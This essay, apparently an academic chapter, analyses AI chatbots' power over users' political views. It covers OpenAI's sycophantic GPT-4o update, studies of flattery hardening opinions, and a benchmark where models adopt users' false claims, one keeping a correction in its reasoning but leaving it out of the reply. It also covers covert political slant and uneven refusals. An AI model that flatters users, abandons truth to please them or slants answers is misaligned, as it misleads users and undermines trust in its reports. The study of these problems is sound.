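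OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The update generally did well on the standard tests, but none of the checks before release measured flattery. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. But the training had rewarded replies that users like, so their approval was weak evidence that the training had worked. Some of the staff who tested the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers weighed these doubts against the good results and released the update, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

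OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as expected. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That remedy could increase the model's influence on users, because in simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, a recommender optimized for long-term results changed its users more than one optimized for short-term results.

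Neither account mentions politics or reports any measurement of users' opinions. OpenAI does say the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Someone angry about immigration who talked to ChatGPT that weekend might have come away angrier, but the evidence that flattery can do this comes from experiments.

### Does flattery harden political opinions?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants stated their views on a political topic and then talked to a chatbot. Some chatbots had instructions to validate the person's views, some to challenge them, and some had no special instructions. The first experiment used GPT-4o and the topic of gun control, and the second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

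*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the flattering chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The researchers had expected the chatbot with no special instructions to make attitudes more extreme too, but it had no significant effect of that kind.

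The third experiment tested the effects of praise and information separately. Flattering chatbots that supplied facts left people with more extreme attitudes than challenging chatbots that supplied facts. When neither kind supplied facts, the difference disappeared. The one-sided choice of facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Influence through selected facts is hard to notice, and participants judged the flattering chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

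Evidence from a larger set of decisions points the other way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a list of 30, which included supporting public policies, redistributing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more flattering one or none, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot already flattered people, offering 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive those choices further apart.

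The more flattering version weakened this effect, leaving its users about as far apart as people who had not talked to a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a flattering chatbot usually tells people something they had not considered, and that this outweighs the flattery.

In both studies, ordinary chatbots did not push people further apart, and adding flattery pushed them in that direction. The results differ on whether heavy flattery is worse than no chatbot at all. This may be partly because people had held their views on guns for years, but had formed a leaning on many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks only minutes before. Nobody knows where the April update would fall on the scale from an ordinary chatbot to a heavily flattering one. It could have hardened some users' political views slightly, but there is no evidence that it did.

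*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments outside politics with 2,405 people, partly about conflicts in the participants' own lives. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This is closer to how many people used ChatGPT in April. OpenAI says it had not fully recognised how often they asked for deeply personal advice.

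### Flattery in newer models

OpenAI could withdraw one update, but flattery has persisted in models from several companies. *AI Pandering (2026)* tested ChatGPT and Grok by having language models play users with different politics and talk to them about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations and recommended different news sources to different users. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's politics more when they could accurately infer those politics from the conversation.

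*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when a user keeps arguing. A second model played a confident but mistaken user and made a new argument at every turn, for up to 25 turns. Each question rested either on a false factual claim, such as that traffic lights weigh the cars on the road, or on a stereotype. A model failed when it asserted the false claim as its own view. The table gives the percentage of 100 questions of each kind on which each model had failed.

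| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

Each model initially got between two and eight questions wrong, and the false-fact figures include those questions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, which may have biased its result. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, but people keep returning to political grievances.

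Gentler tests give lower figures. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy (2026)* compared 17 models and found that the more capable ones reversed their stance less often. Gemini-3-Flash reversed its stance on 5.3 per cent of topics, and the small model Mistral-7B on 55.7 per cent. But flattery has not declined steadily. According to *The Granularity Gap (2026)*, the average flattery score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend over time.

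In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in ten-message conversations, scoring flattery separately from appropriate sympathy. The models either gave in to the user or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive. A developer who reduces flattery therefore still has to decide how the model should treat people, and that decision affects everyone who uses it.

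### A company that can change every conversation

Twice in less than a week, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT talked to its users. No tester or user could have done that, so the company is the obvious first candidate for who holds the power.

Morriss argues that doing something by accident does not show an ability to do it, so it matters whether OpenAI could have produced the flattery on purpose. It almost certainly could, since Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot far more flattering just by changing its instructions, and OpenAI writes instructions for every ChatGPT conversation. But a flattering chatbot, like the simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans studied, could make both sides of a political dispute surer of their views without winning either over.

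Lukes would also ask what OpenAI could have foreseen. Its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its own rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery. After the withdrawal, Ryan Lowe, a former employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. The flattery was foreseeable, but the case that OpenAI could have foreseen any effect on political wants is weaker, as it was with Facebook's voters.

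The republican argument does not depend on what OpenAI did that week. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, defines domination as living under an agent's uncontrolled power. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is unfree because everything depends on the master's continuing goodwill.

Maas applies the idea to AI in sectors such as healthcare and public administration, and traces domination there to three causes. Developers make decisions that affect everyone else, the systems are too opaque for others to hold developers to account, and wider social structures give the people affected few ways to contest those decisions. ChatGPT in April 2025 fits the description fairly well. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and users had no chance to object. A week later, the company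 was still working out what had caused the flattery.

On this view, withdrawing the update does little to clear OpenAI of domination. It shows that the managers used their control well on that occasion. If they had kept the update for its higher approval scores, users could have complained but not overruled them.

The company's users can switch to another chatbot, so it has to listen if it fears losing them. A defender of the company would say that this kept its power under control. The threat of losing users does check faults they notice, such as crude flattery. It works less well against a slow hardening of opinion, because the participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues saw no bias in the chatbots that hardened their opinions.

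Someone might also object that the argument finds domination where there is none. A pharmacist could poison half a town, yet nobody thinks the pharmacist dominates the townspeople. Republican theorists can answer that inspectors, courts and professional bodies control what a pharmacist does. The disagreement about OpenAI is then about how far law and competition controlled a model's conversational style in 2025.

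OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and block a launch if a model's behaviour caused concern. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, understands liberty as protection from the risk of wrongful interference, and distinguishes this from the republican aim of removing the possibility of interference. If OpenAI keeps its word, the risk falls, but interference remains possible because the company wrote the rule and can drop it. OpenAI also spoke of bringing "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour, but Maas is sceptical of consultation that a developer offers voluntarily.

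Power over people is not always domination, a term that Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves for illegitimate power over others. He borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. ChatGPT's users had agreed to use a chatbot, and many wanted its advice, but they had not agreed to a version that told them what they wanted to hear, and most could not have known they were getting one.

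Even if OpenAI did dominate its users in this sense, that would show only that it held power over them. Whether it exercised power over their political wants in those four days depends on whether any of those wants changed.

### Can a crowd of raters hold power?

The users whose ratings trained the model did more than the managers to reward flattery. They were strangers, and most would never have any contact with one another. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, distinguishes groups, which have an internal structure such as rules for making decisions, from aggregates, which have none. He says that either can have power over others. Meta is a group, while Facebook's users, like the users who rated the model, are an aggregate.

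Some aggregates plainly have power in this sense. Depositors who all withdraw their savings can ruin a bank without coordinating, and its directors have good reason to keep them content. OpenAI's raters resemble the depositors in one respect. If most of them had marked down flattering replies, the new signal would have discouraged flattery. The outcome therefore varied with what the raters wanted, which is Abizadeh's condition for power that works without anyone's deliberate effort.

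It is less clear that the raters wanted flattery. People preferred flattering chatbots in experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that a majority chose flattering chatbots because they felt most understood, not for the quality of the advice. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The studies offered different alternatives, since Rathje and colleagues compared flattery with a chatbot that argued back. People seem to like some agreement and dislike being contradicted, but that doesn't mean they wanted the April model.

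Each rater also judged one reply without knowing how the rating would affect anyone else. A woman who gave a thumbs-up to a kind answer about her divorce did not choose how ChatGPT would discuss immigration with a stranger. Lukes asks whether a group's members could have organised themselves to act differently, and these users could not. They did not know who the other raters were, had no way to contact them, and did not know how much their own ratings would count.

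A bank cannot cancel its depositors' influence, because they own their savings. OpenAI, by contrast, chose to use the ratings, set their weight and could have ignored them, so the raters influenced training only because the company allowed it. The raters had more independent power as customers, whose reactions over that weekend helped persuade OpenAI to act.

### The model and Lazar's three conditions

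Lazar also thinks that an AI system can itself hold power. Roughly, he says, one party very likely has power over another if it can substantially affect the other, can do otherwise and is not under some other agent's effective control. A program that applies fixed rules fails this test, because its users are really subject to whoever installed it. A system may pass if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and at too large a scale for its makers to control. Lazar thinks chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly exercise power over their users. He adds that the agency needed for this is quite different from moral agency or consciousness.

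*Substantial effects.* The measured effects of flattery on each person's political attitudes were small, but Lazar points out that small effects can add up. Moving each voter a fraction of a per cent towards one side could decide an evenly divided election. But flattery pushes the two sides apart instead of moving everyone the same way, so its effects on a vote would largely cancel out, even if each side came to trust the other less. In Lazar's terms, GPT-4o had a small degree of influence over each person, but across a wide range of subjects and a very large number of people.

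The influence also started with the user, because a flattering model repeats the user's own opinions in a stronger form. There is no sign that GPT-4o had political aims of its own for anyone to serve.

*The ability to do otherwise.* In one sense, nearly every language model could have answered differently, because chatbots usually pick each word partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. This ability is no more significant than a die's ability to land on different numbers.

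Lukes sets a stricter requirement. He treats human power as typically two-way, meaning that whoever has it can use it or refrain. Fire has no such choice, because dry wood and air are enough to make it burn. GPT-4o flattered less after OpenAI changed its instructions, but the choice to refrain was OpenAI's.

Tang and colleagues offer the best evidence on the other side. When models with readable reasoning gave in, the correct answer still appeared in that reasoning in 50 to 89 per cent of the turns analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model "chooses to please a user".

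That is more than fire can do, because the system had represented an alternative that was available to it. But it doesn't show that the system made a choice. Written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces an answer, as Williams and colleagues warned, and training on approval could produce a model that writes down the truth and then reliably gives a different answer. A better test would be whether what the model writes in its reasoning ever causes it to stick to the truth when pleasing the user would have scored higher. GPT-4o didn't write out its reasoning before answering, so there is no comparable evidence about the April update.

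Parents and teachers give children many of their dispositions, and the children still grow up able to act or refrain. This is a reason to doubt the objection, which some people would raise, that no such evidence could settle the matter because OpenAI's training gave the model all its dispositions. An adult may differ from a model in being able to examine those dispositions and resist some of them. Whether any current model can do that is an open question, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that GPT-4o did.

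*Freedom from effective control.* The withdrawal is the strongest evidence that GPT-4o lacked this freedom. OpenAI changed the model's instructions in one evening and replaced the model within about a day of deciding to, and GPT-4o could do nothing to stop it. Bales describes how AI systems might come to dominate people, but his systems control much of the economy and the armed forces and can ignore any pressure to respect human interests. GPT-4o was nowhere near that free from control.

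But the control OpenAI exercised on Sunday night did not undo the conversations people had been having with the model since Friday. For two days or more, the model answered an enormous number of people in a way its makers had not intended and did not yet understand. They could not have read more than a tiny fraction of those replies. If effective control means being able to prevent an effect, OpenAI did not have it over the flattery during those days.

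OpenAI did have control over the release. Its testers had raised doubts about the update, and managers discussed holding it back. They could have done so without knowing exactly what was wrong with it, even if they had poor control over how the model would behave once released. The April case therefore gives only limited support to the claim that the model escaped its makers' control.

Those who think the system is only a tool can also explain the surprise, since tools can behave unpredictably. When the head of an axe flies off and injures a bystander, nobody concludes that the axe had power over the bystander. Learning makes a difference only if it gives the system something like aims that it pursues against its makers' corrections, and the April model showed no sign of resisting correction. The tool view fits that model better than Lazar's confident verdict does.

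It will fit worse if companies can no longer withdraw a model quickly, for instance because hospitals and ministries rely on it. Lazar expects power to shift towards the systems as people depend more on models no one understands. On his conditions, this could happen without any change in the model, because the third condition concerns what other agents can do to the model.

### Does learning leave a gap in responsibility?

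If the model had no power and nobody at OpenAI intended the flattery, it may seem that nobody was responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this worry the responsibility gap in 2004. We usually blame people only for what they could control and foresee. The makers of a learning system do not write its behaviour line by line and often can't predict it. The system itself can't deserve blame, so it may do harm for which nobody is to blame.

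Maas describes a related gap in accountability: opaque systems make it hard to establish who should answer for what. On Lazar's account of opacity, this is hard because any given effect of a system like ChatGPT might come from the original training data, the later training on examples, the reward signals or the software around the model. In April, several teams' improvements may each have contributed a little. The people who worked on memory and those who added the ratings could all truthfully say that their own change had looked beneficial.

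One reply is that the gap appears only when we describe the harm too narrowly. People had predicted that training on approval could produce flattery, even though nobody could have predicted what ChatGPT would say to a particular user on 26 April. Similarly, a brewer whose beer makes drivers drunk doesn't escape blame because he didn't predict which car would crash. This reply works well for the flattery but is less convincing for a change in political wants, which fewer people had reason to expect.

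Others hold the managers responsible for deciding to release something unpredictable, because whoever puts such a system in front of 500 million people accepts the risk of what it does. But if the risk was reasonable, the managers may deserve no blame even when the release turns out badly, and part of the responsibility gap remains.

A third reply draws on Hayward's distinction between moral and political responsibility. A company can have a duty to explain, repair and compensate whether or not anyone in it was at fault, and OpenAI accepted something like this when it wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". Such duties make the company accountable, but there may still be no one to blame. A critic may fear that a company that pays for its failures without anyone being at fault will come to treat the payments as a cost of business. The usual answer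 is to make named managers responsible for approving a model's behaviour, so that they are at fault if they approve it carelessly.

Lukes and Lazar disagree about whether exercising power requires responsibility. Lukes thinks it does, so on his view a model that cannot be responsible cannot exercise power. Lazar separates the two and can say that a model has power even though it would make no sense to blame it. His view allows a responsibility gap in exactly the cases where power has passed to the system. On Lukes's view, such a case is closer to what Mills called fate, unless some person or organisation could have foreseen the effect and prevented it.

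The gap would be hardest to close if the change took years. Suppose ten successive models, each a little too agreeable, left voters much surer of their opinions. By the time anyone measured the change, most of those models would be out of use and many of the engineers would have moved on, so nobody could withdraw the cause over a weekend. But the company would still exist, and it could still owe an explanation for effects that none of its current staff had produced.

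## Chatbots with an unrequested political slant and Foucault's power without a holder

Flattery pushes different people's opinions in opposite directions, but a chatbot that leans the same way with everyone could change the result of a vote. Most of the larger language models lean slightly left on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026). But their makers sell them as general assistants, and someone who asks one to explain rent control has not asked for a political slant.

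If nobody planned a chatbot's political slant, it is hard to say whose power it would be. The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault thought that power often works without anyone holding it, and his account may fit this case better than those of Lukes or Morriss. But we first need to know whether an unrequested slant changes what people want, and many of the experiments on slanted chatbots used models that researchers had told to take a side.

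### Models told to take a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds of them had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue for one side. Of the people whose assistant favoured social media, 45 per cent later said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. Few people noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, and even among those whose assistant argued against their own view, only 30 per cent did.

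Whether social media is good for society is a judgement more than a political want, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers dealt with policies. In one of its two experiments, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Suggestions in favour of the tests moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with those who wrote alone. Opinions moved even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. A plain list of the same arguments had a weaker effect.

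In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with the slanted assistant moved towards its side, unlike those who wrote alone. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. The researchers measured only short-term effects.

Chatbots can also change how people divide public money. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans each played a mayor dividing funds among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each participant discussed a draft budget with a version of GPT-3.5 that had been given liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. Democrats who got the conservative version moved 5.7 per cent of the total out of education and put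 5.5 per cent more into veterans' services. Republicans who got the liberal version took 6.6 per cent out of public safety and gave education 5 per cent more.

Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can therefore move opinions in a direction they choose, at least for the length of an experiment. On Morriss's theory this is a much clearer case of power than X's feed, because X's owner may not have known how to steer anyone. But in all of these experiments, somebody had chosen the direction.

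### Models left to their defaults

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, studied 935 registered American voters who were choosing between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Of these, 695 discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo in five exchanges. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Before and after the conversation, each voter divided 100 points between the two candidates. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among undecided voters, and did not change among Biden supporters.

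The most noticed result is that Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. It grew so much because the researchers counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote. A safer estimate compares the chatbot users with 240 people who instead wrote down their thoughts about the candidates. By that measure, the conversations raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

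Potter and colleagues could not tell whether the slant caused people to change their minds. Llama 3 gave the most pro-Biden replies, yet it had the least effect on Trump supporters, some of whom came away liking Biden less. Among undecided voters, however, more pro-Biden replies were associated with larger shifts. The information in a conversation may also change people's views, whatever the tone. Fisher and colleagues found that even their neutral chatbot moved supporters of both parties in a liberal direction on little-known topics that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900. People may simply approve of this law once they learn that it bans trade in illegally caught wildlife.

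Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, used only factually accurate text. They gave 1,912 people short histories, some from Wikipedia and others from GPT-4o, of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and of 1968 student protests over minority representation in universities. On a scale where 5 is the most liberal, readers of GPT-4o's default version averaged 3.57 on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, while Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47. This difference is fragile, since it is statistically significant for the whole sample but disappears when liberals, moderates and conservatives are analyzed separately.

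The most direct comparison finds no effect of a model's default slant. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on guns, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned each person to talk for three minutes with a model told to argue one side, a model told only to stay on the topic, a model that presented both sides, or no model. They had picked the models that leaned furthest left or right on that topic in earlier tests. Models told to argue a side moved people 10.6 percentage points more than models without that instruction. The uninstructed models moved people by −0.2 points, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The 3.5-point average that they report across all the models comes from the ones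 told to argue a side.

The two main studies may disagree because they measured different things. A 100-point scale registers a slight warming towards a candidate, while a yes-or-no answer on one proposal often stays the same after a small shift in opinion. The models had also changed between the studies. For a single short conversation about a policy, Aldahoul and colleagues' result deserves more weight because their sample was larger and they compared instructed and uninstructed models directly. That result may not hold for someone who consults the same chatbot every day for a year.

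None of these experiments on default models checked a week later whether opinions had moved back. Potter and colleagues note that the effects of political campaigns usually fade. They also cite an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for more than two months, but the researchers in that experiment had set out to persuade.

### How a small shift could decide an election

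Suppose five million people vote in a state, and candidate A leads candidate B by 2,520,000 votes to 2,480,000. A million of the voters have discussed the election with a chatbot that leans towards B. If the conversations move 3% of them from A to B, 30,000 votes change sides and B wins by 20,000. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, since A loses one and B gains one. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing-assistant studies, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that to change the outcome of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania".

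The example assumes that the shift lasts. If half of it has worn off by election day, only 15,000 people switch and A still wins by 10,000. The example also assumes that the shift changes votes. A Trump supporter who gives Biden 11 points instead of 8 will still vote for Trump, so a rise of 1.6 points in Biden's average does not mean that 1.6 per cent of voters changed sides. If uninstructed models have as little effect as Aldahoul and colleagues found, the result does not change.

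### Where an unrequested slant comes from

Aldahoul and colleagues also collected political questions that people had asked ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and sent them to five newer models. Three language models then classified the replies. The table shows the percentage of replies in each class for 883 questions.

| Source of the replies | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
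| ChatGPT (original replies) | 6.5 | 80.8 | 12.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0 | 64.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 76.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 79.6 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4 | 66.2 | 20.4 |

The judges often disagreed, and they may have leanings of their own. Still, the companies behind these models are American, French and Chinese, so they are unlikely to have agreed on a political line.

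One possible source of the slant is the text that models learn from. Potter and colleagues mention a suggestion that recent web writing is more liberal than older writing. There is better evidence that the slant comes from a later stage, the further training called tuning. Aldahoul and colleagues put survey questions about policy to three base models, which had learned only to predict text, and the answers were mostly near the political centre. Tuned versions of the same models answered much more like voters who call themselves strong Democrats. Potter and colleagues had found a similar difference in simulated votes, where the base version of Mixtral, a French model, chose Trump 53 times out of 100 and the tuned version never did.

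Tuning can have this effect without anyone wanting it. Suppose raters compare two answers about the minimum wage, and 55 in 100 prefer the one that dwells on poor families because it sounds kinder. Training rewards the kind of answer that wins more often, so the model may end up writing that way nearly every time, even though only a slim majority of raters preferred it. This would fit another of Aldahoul and colleagues' findings, that the base models gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers while the tuned ones were about as consistent as strong partisans. But neither research group could identify which part of the tuning was responsible.

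Company rules are the most deliberate source. Shu and colleagues mention Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which generated racist and antisemitic posts on X after a change in its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. Somebody at xAI must have intended a change of tone, but that doesn't show anyone intended those posts. Political intention is harder to find among the raters. A rater who prefers the kinder answer about wages intends to reward kindness, and may not notice that the two answers differ politically.

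### Foucault on power that nobody owns

Despite their disagreements, Lukes and Morriss both treat power as something that someone has. Foucault rejected that view in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), where he wrote that people do not acquire, seize or share power. It exists only in relations, while people act on one another, as a doctor acts on a patient or a foreman on a worker. Power in this sense comes from below as well as from above, and it always meets resistance, as when the worker slows down while the foreman isn't looking. Morriss would call this the exercise fallacy, since it equates power with its use.

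*Discipline and Punish* (1975) describes how armies, schools, hospitals and workshops made people orderly without much violence, by drilling, timing, examining and ranking them. An examination measures how far each pupil is from a norm, which is partly a description of what pupils usually do and partly a standard they ought to meet. People who live under a norm for long enough begin to judge themselves by it. Foucault calls power productive because, besides forbidding things, it helps to make people into diligent pupils or problem children, who come to think of themselves in those terms.

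The book's best-known example is the Panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A guard in a central tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners can't see the guard. Since someone might be watching at any moment, the prisoners monitor their own behavior, and it hardly matters who is in the tower or whether anyone is there.

Foucault also described power relations as "both intentional and nonsubjective". He meant that the people involved have aims, often explicit ones, but nobody designed what their actions add up to. He told the scholars Hubert Dreyfus and Paul Rabinow that people know what they do and often why, but "what they don't know is what what they do does". In a 1977 interview he gave the example of French industrial towns such as Mulhouse in the early nineteenth century. Employers who wanted their workers to stay built housing and pressed them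 to marry. Savings banks and shopkeepers made it harder to leave, and philanthropists supplied a moral justification. Together these efforts formed a coherent strategy for keeping workers in place, but one could not name the person who had thought of it.

In his later work, Foucault described power as a way of governing. *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, an article that applies his ideas to AI, quotes him as saying that exercising power means "conducting conduct", and that to govern is "to structure the eventual field of action of others". For example, when a town narrows a road, most drivers slow down, though no one has forbidden them to drive fast. Foucault thought that this kind of power can be exercised only over free people, who could act in several different ways. He called what we do to objects capacity rather than power, and he would not have called it a power relation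 if one person could do absolutely anything to another, as to a thing.

### A chatbot and the reasonable middle

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a balanced summary of the immigration debate. The chatbot has to call some of the people concerned "illegal", "undocumented" or something else. It may present two positions as extremes and a third as the compromise, and add a caution only to one side's figures. Each choice might be defensible, but if the same choices recur in millions of replies, users learn which words are ordinary and which positions need justifying. The student can still want something outside the ordinary range, but will have to defend it in class more than someone whose view falls within it.

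*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) calls such patterns "covert political bias" and gives selective caveats and uneven scrutiny as examples. Users can seldom detect them in one reply, because they show up only across many. Potter and colleagues asked 18 models about the drawbacks of Biden's and Trump's policies. The models refused to answer 35.6 per cent of the time for Biden's policies and 16.9 per cent of the time for Trump's.

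The political middle is hard to locate. When Aldahoul and colleagues had models vote on bills as members of Congress, most came out between the two parties. When they had models answer as ordinary voters, all were on the Democratic side. The researchers avoid the term "political bias" because it assumes a neutral point that nobody has defined. Foucault would have added that power relations settle where the middle is. On that view, a chatbot that much of the public consults helps to set the middle against which people measure its slant.

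The experiments with writing assistants come closest to showing how this might work on a person. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people with no firm opinion may infer one from what they find themselves writing, which would help explain why writing with the assistant had more effect than reading a list of the same arguments. This is a small example of Foucault's claim that practices in schools and barracks form the people who take part in them. The posts also reach readers who never see the assistant. Because somebody set the slant in these experiments, they support Foucault's account of how norms form people but don't show that power can lack a holder.

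A norm works best when people don't see it as anyone's opinion. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which people resisted opposing views less when they came from a chatbot, because they saw it as less biased and less intent on persuading them than a human source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), some Americans read a message about chatbots' possible political bias before a short conversation with ChatGPT, and those who thought it biased were harder to persuade. Yet warnings did not reduce the slanted writing assistant's influence on its users. Perhaps people find it easier to discount someone else's argument than a suggested ending to a sentence they have already begun to type.

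Slanted models also come about in a way that resembles Mulhouse in some ways. Raters reward answers that sound kind, lawyers want no scandals, and engineers want better scores, but none of them need have aimed at a political position. Lukes connects his own work with that of the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who asked how people come to consent to a system that exploits them. On one reading of Gramsci, a ruling class wins that consent through its control of culture. That reading fits the default slant rather badly, because Aldahoul and colleagues find the lean to the left concentrated on subjects such as healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, where it is not obvious that a large technology company gains if its customers move left.

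But the comparison with Mulhouse also has a weak point. The measures taken there added up to a strategy because they kept workers in place, which employers wanted. It is much less clear what the slant in chatbots would be a strategy for. Perhaps the aims behind chatbots add up only to an inoffensive product, and the slant is a side effect.

### Is algorithmic power productive?

Koszeghy (2025), in *Mindless Scrolls*, argues that one form of algorithmic power is not productive in Foucault's sense. Many writers distinguish algorithmic from productive power by saying that people under algorithmic power do not reflect. Koszeghy understands reflection here in a minimal sense, as having the intentional states, such as beliefs and purposes, that a person needs to act intentionally at all. Productive power works through these states, and so does intimidation, since a threat works only on someone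 who understands it and decides to give in. Behavioural nudging can work without them. For example, a feed may keep someone scrolling past midnight without ever giving them anything to decide.

If he is right, Foucault's account of how norms form people applies poorly to much of what feeds do. It applies better to a chatbot. The student who asks about immigration has a purpose, reads the reasons in the reply and uses them in an essay. This counts as reflection in Koszeghy's sense even if she never notices the slant, because he does not require people to be aware of the influence. The writing assistant is a less clear case. People in those experiments were writing on purpose, but some people's views shifted after they saw suggestions they had decided not to use. The researchers could not establish whether the shift went through their beliefs and purposes or bypassed them.

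*Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?* objects to Foucault's separation of power over people from capacity over things. It argues that generative AI resists its users whenever it produces more than they asked for. On that view, an unrequested slant would count as resistance. But a slant that comes from the raters' tastes is weak evidence that the model is resisting anyone, and GPT-4o did nothing to oppose its own withdrawal. Foucault's distinction seems to hold for now.

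### What his critics say

Lukes criticises the stronger readings of Foucault, on which power forms people entirely, including the self that might resist. If that were true, every want would be a product of power, and it would make no sense to ask what people would choose without it. Lukes thinks that, without the exaggeration, this is the ordinary sociological idea that people grow up into roles and practices that are "culturally and socially given", which everyone who studies socialisation already knew. He also complains that Foucault described how disciplinary institutions were supposed to work but seldom asked how well they did.

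This last complaint applies directly to chatbots. It is easy to write a persuasive description of how default wording forms citizens, but Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect when people talked to slanted models for three minutes. In the study by Potter and colleagues, some Trump supporters held their position more firmly after reading pro-Biden replies. A defender of Foucault can answer that norms work over years and that Foucault always expected resistance. Both points are fair, but they make the claim harder to test, and a defender who relies on them ought to say what result after a year or two would count against it. On the charge of exaggeration, a defender can give up the strong reading and lose little, since it is enough that some of the standards by which people judge their wants come from practices they did not choose.

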